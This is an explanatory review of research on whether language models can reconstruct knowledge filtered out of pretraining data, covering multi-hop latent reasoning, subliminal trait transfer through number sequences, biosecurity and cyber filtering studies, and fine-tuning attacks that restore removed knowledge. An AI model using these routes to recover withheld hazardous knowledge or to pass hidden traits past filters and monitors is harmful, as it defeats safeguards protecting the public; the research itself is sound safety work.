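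Models could often answer two-step questions when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. They also had some success when only the first fact was new. After learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama could sometimes name Scala's creator when asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 data sets of this kind, it correctly answered about 20% of two-step questions, although it could state over 99% of the first facts and about 65% of the second ones.

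Balesni and colleagues suspected that models have trouble joining the two facts because they may represent Hay differently as the output of the first fact than as the input of the second. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found support for this in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, where they trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on symbolic facts. The training data contained every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-step questions. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in such questions during training, even if the first hadn't. It always failed if the second fact had appeared only on its own.

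The researchers traced this to a division of labour between layers:

1. When the model learns "Hay was born in Showing" by itself, the lower layers look up Showing, and the upper layers only pass it on to the output. A linear formula could describe what the upper layers did almost perfectly.
2. In a two-step question, the lower layers are needed to find Hay. The upper layers would have to look up Hay's birthplace, which they have never learned to do for this fact.

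To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues ran the model's four layers twice in a row, so that the weights that looked up the first fact could also look up the second. This looped network succeeded on all types of two-step question. The explanation would also account for Balesni's result with Scala. A language model's training data probably includes many texts in which someone mentions Scala indirectly and then says something about its creator, so the model's upper layers would have been trained on that second step.

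Training a model to combine some facts doesn't seem to help it combine others. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models on facts about invented people until the models could answer 97% of single-fact questions, and tried nine ways of adding text that combines facts. The models could then answer new two-step questions about the people in those texts, but never about people whose facts had appeared only separately.

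Looping may not be a general solution either. In Zhang and Chen (2026), *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, an ordinary looped transformer answered almost none of the questions whose middle entity had never occurred in a two-step example. A modified design passes this entity to the second loop in the form the model uses for input words. Two of its three variants were almost perfect when trained only on the answers. When the network was trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, its accuracy rose and then declined. The decline came from the second step, although the model could still recall both facts.

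### Longer chains in newer models

Most of these experiments use new facts and fairly small models. With facts from their original training, larger models do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer questions without writing out any steps. For example, they had to give the motto of the US state whose position in the order of joining the union equals selenium's atomic number. Selenium is element 34, Kansas was the 34th state, and its motto is "Ad astra per aspera".

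| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, so GPT-4 shows no sign of three-step reasoning. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. Models generally improved over time, though Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro depend on Greenblatt adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contain no useful information but give the model more tokens over which to compute. Without them, Gemini's score on three-step questions was 18% instead of 34%. Gemini also has no setting that turns its written reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong. Some hidden reasoning might still have gone undetected.

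Chaining facts is harder for these models than combining facts they can recall independently. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro correctly added uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of such sums, they scored 86% and 89%. When they also had to name the element whose atomic number equaled the sum, their scores fell to 7% and 36%.

Opus 4.5 could follow two or three steps perfectly, and four steps more than 75% of the time, when the prompt repeated the question along with tables of all the facts it needed. So its difficulty was mostly in using facts from memory as intermediate steps. How well known the facts are may also matter. Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% on two-step questions about more familiar facts, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

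## Does removing dangerous text remove the knowledge?

Suppose a filter removes every document that states some fact F, leaving a set of documents R. The data-censorship problem is to determine how much a learner can still infer about F from R.

Information theory offers a measure. The entropy H(F) is the uncertainty about F, in bits, before the learner reads anything. If F is equally likely to be any of 16 possibilities, H(F) is 4. H(F | R) is the average uncertainty left after reading R, so the remaining documents give away

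I(F; R) = H(F) − H(F | R)

bits about F. If this is zero, R is no help to any learner, however clever. If it equals H(F), the documents determine F, and a learner can miss it only because the computation is too hard or because training doesn't carry it out. Removing every statement of F guarantees neither extreme.

### Two harmless documents

Let F be a string of four bits, say 1011. Someone flips a fair coin four times to get a string A, say 0110, and adds F to it bit by bit, modulo 2. The result is B = 1101. One document in the corpus contains A and another contains B.

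| What the learner has read | Bits learned about F |
|---|---|
| A alone | 0 |
| B alone | 0 |
| A and B | 4 |

A is only a record of coin flips. B is just as uninformative, because the coin flips make all 16 values of B equally likely whatever F is. But anyone who adds the two strings gets 1011.

No filter that scores documents one at a time can distinguish these two strings from random noise. B is as likely as a random string to receive any given score, even if the filter's designer knows F. The filter must therefore either delete random strings in general or let these two through as often as any others. A filter could compare documents in pairs, but a corpus of 410 million documents has about 84 quadrillion pairs. The writer could also defeat pairwise comparison by splitting F into three strings, any two of which reveal nothing about F. Cryptographers use the same method to share a secret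 among several people.

In most ordinary text, though, a single document reveals part of the answer. For example, one distance to City 50337 rules out most of the globe. A filter can also search for whatever links the scattered documents, such as the city's code name, if its designer thinks of that link.

Such combinations are also less worrying because gradient descent struggles to learn parity functions of many bits, and models mostly failed to combine two new facts from separate documents unless they wrote out the step between them. So if F emerges only from many documents together, and no smaller group gives a clue to it, a model trained in the usual way will probably not find it. This inference is unproven, since the parity results concern random inputs and particular networks. A language model that had memorised A and B could recall both strings and add them in its chain of thought.

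### Preferences hidden in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) produced training data that looks harmless but still changes a model. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning.

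This works only if the two models share a starting point. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers trained a model from a different family on the same numbers. A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. For any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. One step of gradient descent towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

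ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size. The product of this change with Δ is η|JΔ|², which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. With a different starting point, the argument fails.

Filtering documents by their content may therefore not be enough if they were written by a model closely related to the one being trained. But in the experiments, models passed on preferences and other tendencies. The results don't show that a model can learn a withheld scientific fact from lists of numbers.

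### Ignorance of a set of facts

If a model trained on filtered text still answers some questions about the removed subject, it may have reconstructed the answers, the filter may have missed documents that state them, or the model may be using general skills, including guessing well on tests.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) went furthest in separating these explanations. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, aiming to keep them from learning facts related to biological weapons. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts from neighbouring fields.

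The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which came to 8.4% of the 410 million documents in the main corpus. On a labelled test set, it flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were ones it was meant to catch.

A model could beat chance on the test without knowing the subject by always choosing the longest answer, which scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. They also used a second version of the test in which the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare the four.

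| Training data | Biology test, options visible | Biology test, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

With the options hidden, the filtered model did no better than chance, so the documents that the filter missed had no measurable effect. There may still have been many of them. The researchers also built a classifier, which at a stricter setting flagged about 3.9 million documents in the main corpus. If the term list missed 1.8% of a similar number, about 70,000 got through.

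There was no sign of reconstruction either. The filtered model scored ten points above chance when it could compare the options, but this was most likely due to general skill at ruling out answers. A failed experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers added documents full of deliberately false biology to confuse the model further, its scores often rose. False documents shouldn't teach correct answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the biological vocabulary made the model better at exploiting patterns in the test.

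They also checked whether the filtered model scored lower only because it was unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. Training a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 such questions raised both scores by about two points, so the gap remained.

The chance-level score is weaker evidence against reconstruction than it seems. The models were weak even by the standards of 2025, and they answered without writing out any reasoning. The filter probably also removed much of the ordinary biology that a better model could have used to work out the answers, since more than half of what the term list flagged in the test set was off target.

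### Training the knowledge back in

Anyone can continue to train a model whose weights are public. This matters for the data-censorship problem because a model that has the knowledge but doesn't show it should start showing it after a little more training. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards added after training consistently failed within several hundred steps of further training.

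The filtered models withstood further training for far longer. After 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from scientific papers about the removed subject, they still performed worse than the unfiltered model. Training on unrelated text had no effect on them, though it quickly undid one of the other safeguards. The knowledge therefore seems to have been absent, not just suppressed.

An attacker who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training documents will be harder to obtain than computing time, since the WMDP data sets cost over $200,000 to make. But that cost includes writing the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need.

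### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). They trained models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered documents. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on harmless subjects didn't drop significantly.

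The other two thirds could have any of the three causes. The researchers used ordinary multiple-choice questions, so test-taking skill may account for part of the remaining score. They also had no reliable count of missed documents, because they tested their classifiers on text that a language model had written.

Results on the artificial documents turned out to be misleading. The classifier that did best on them was a large model given written instructions. When Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on real data, the filtered model answered the dangerous questions slightly better than the unfiltered one. They used a smaller, specially trained classifier instead. They left open how well the filtered models would resist further training.

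### Removing words instead of documents

A harmless document can contain a dangerous sentence, and a document filter must either delete the whole document or leave the sentence in. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives a precedent for models learning from such scattered fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from short French quotations in English documents.

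The researchers instead labelled individual tokens as medical or not. In one version, called removal, they replaced each medical token with a neutral marker. In another, called loss masking, the model could still read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. They kept biology in the training data and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

The researchers measured the effect by comparing how much computation filtered and unfiltered models would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, removal multiplied the computation needed by more than 7,000, while document filtering multiplied it by about 30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams.

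The gap widened with each increase in model size, up to 1.8 billion parameters. If models were working out medicine from biology, larger models should have been better at it and the gap should have narrowed. However, the paper raises the possibility that the trend will reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

Comparing loss masking with removal suggests that models learn something from text they only read as context. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a model filtered by loss masking needed less than a quarter as much further training on medical text as one filtered by removal. This is probably because a model has to make sense of the medical words in a sentence to predict the ordinary words that follow.

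The classifier was trained to recognise medical knowledge, so it may miss tokens that look unrelated to medicine but make a model better at it. This is a milder form of the problem with A and B, and the experiment can't show how often it occurs.

### Measuring what slips through

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested how much missed documents matter by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. Because they knew each story's language, they could hide an exact share of the Spanish stories from the filter. Even when the filter missed only a few, the model became much better at Spanish.

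Their own method, selective gradient masking, doesn't delete anything. It reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject:

1. When a document has the label "unwanted", training adjusts only the reserved weights.
2. When a document has the label "safe", the reserved weights are switched off.
3. Documents without a clear label can adjust all the weights.
4. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

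Even without labels, Spanish stories mostly changed the reserved weights, because those weights already handled Spanish. In one run, the model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the last step, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000, which means a leakage of about 0.7% into the rest of the network. Leakage was smaller in larger models, but the largest one tested had only 64 million parameters.

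Shilov and colleagues then removed biology knowledge from a model trained on English Wikipedia and measured how much biology text it took to restore it to the level of an unfiltered model.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filter for biology articles | 85 million |
| Filter for biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
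| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. A model trained on everything except the biology articles therefore still needed over 60% as much biology text as the corpus contained. It seems to have learned some biology from the rest of Wikipedia, but not most of it. The comparison is rough because further training doesn't work at the same pace as the original training.

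The model learned less biology with the wider filter than with the narrow one. It must therefore have learned some biology from articles on medicine and chemistry. But those articles may have stated biological facts outright, so the experiment can't show whether the model reconstructed any of those facts.

Gradient masking needs about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. It also wouldn't obviously help with A and B, because neither string resembles the unwanted subject, so nothing would direct either one to the reserved weights.

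### A skill that survived filtering

The Chinese company Moonshot used filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts it in the three-trillion-parameter class. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights and removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The figures below come from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, as reported in Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

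| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the model's task failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

General skill is a natural explanation. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read code, guess what will go wrong, test the guess and correct mistakes, and K3.1 Pro had practised much of this in ordinary programming. But Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so K3 may already have contained knowledge that later filtering couldn't remove. The filter may also have missed a lot of dangerous text. Without the filter's error rate, or a version trained from scratch on filtered data, we can't tell from the three scores which explanation is right.

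K3 may be a counterexample to the idea that programming skill is enough, because it did well on general tests but poorly at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned mostly from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. If so, the missing data did limit K3's hacking ability. But this is a hypothesis based partly on a US official's accusation, and K3.1 Pro then more than doubled the score despite the cuts.

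### Can competence fill the gap?

If a filter removes every statement that the thousandth prime number is 7,919, any model that can test numbers for divisibility can still work it out. But if the filter removes a bakery's telephone number, a model can't recover it, however intelligent it is, because almost nothing else in the world depends on that number.

Supporters of filtering think that much dangerous knowledge is more like the telephone number. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise scientific facts that come from a small share of the documents. The filtered models' chance-level scores on the biology test and the large amount of further training they needed both fit this view. O'Brien and colleagues don't expect filtering to work for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which require no precise knowledge. Other researchers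 had found that removing toxic text could even make models easier to manipulate.

Critics reply that a model able to do useful science must understand the principles behind the removed facts. It could then work out many of those facts, perhaps when asked a question that describes a result without naming the forbidden subject. On this view, a filter strong enough to prevent this would also ruin the model for legitimate work. The filtering studies mostly used direct questions, so they hardly tested this objection. Apart from Moonshot's, the studies that reported model size used models with at most a few billion parameters.

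Results from recent models partly support the critics. Researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find a new attack on the signature scheme HAWK, so no document in the model's training data can have stated it. But cryptography is easier for models than many fields because they can check their ideas by calculation. If only a laboratory experiment can check an answer, a model can propose many plausible ones without learning which is right. Filtering will therefore probably stay effective longer for measured details and practical know-how than for anything a model can derive and test on a computer.

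### Reasoning and searching at use time

A model that didn't infer F during training can still search for it when someone asks, or work it out step by step from what it remembers. Neither method requires out-of-context reasoning, and filtering the training data doesn't prevent either.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the first route in a simple form. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models had lost the facts, but they did well when given the relevant abstract with each question, so they could still read and use the information.

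Circuit breaking, a different safeguard, helped by disrupting the model's internal activity whenever it processed the unwanted subject. Models with this safeguard had trouble answering questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstracts.

In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues thought that such an attack would usually add little, because a person with a search tool could read the same papers without a model. That is less reassuring now that models can work as agents, which find the papers, read them and carry out much of the work that follows. Filtering still forces the model to look up the missing information. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch or block those searches, but not once people run the weights themselves.

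*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* argues that a filtered model would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject, which would give monitoring systems more to detect. This too helps only if someone is monitoring and the model writes down the steps it actually uses.

### A test that could isolate reconstruction

A cleaner experiment would train three models, the first on all the documents, the second on those that don't state F, and the third on those that neither state nor imply F. If the second model answers questions about F more accurately than the third, and nobody has overlooked a statement of F, the difference must come from the documents that imply F. The researchers would also have to replace the deleted text with unrelated text of similar quality, so that the third model isn't worse at the subject in general.

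The experiments with City 50337 and other invented names come close to this, since no earlier document could have stated the answer. But the researchers wrote their documents to imply the answer, and real corpora may contain nothing similar.

A test with a historical cut-off can use real text instead. By the end of 1845, astronomers had published decades of observations in which Uranus strayed from its predicted path. The following year, Urbain Le Verrier used such observations to calculate where an unknown planet must be, and Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. A researcher could train a model only on text from before 1846 and ask it where to point a telescope. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the model had reconstructed the planet's position, provided that the training data contained no later text, such as a misdated document or a modern editor's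 footnote.

A wrong answer would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1846 than a modern model is trained on, so the model might fail for lack of general skill. Le Verrier also needed months of calculation, so a model that had to answer at once might fail because it couldn't write out the intermediate steps. The researcher would have to test the model both with and without a chain of thought, because only the test without one shows what the model had already inferred from its training documents.
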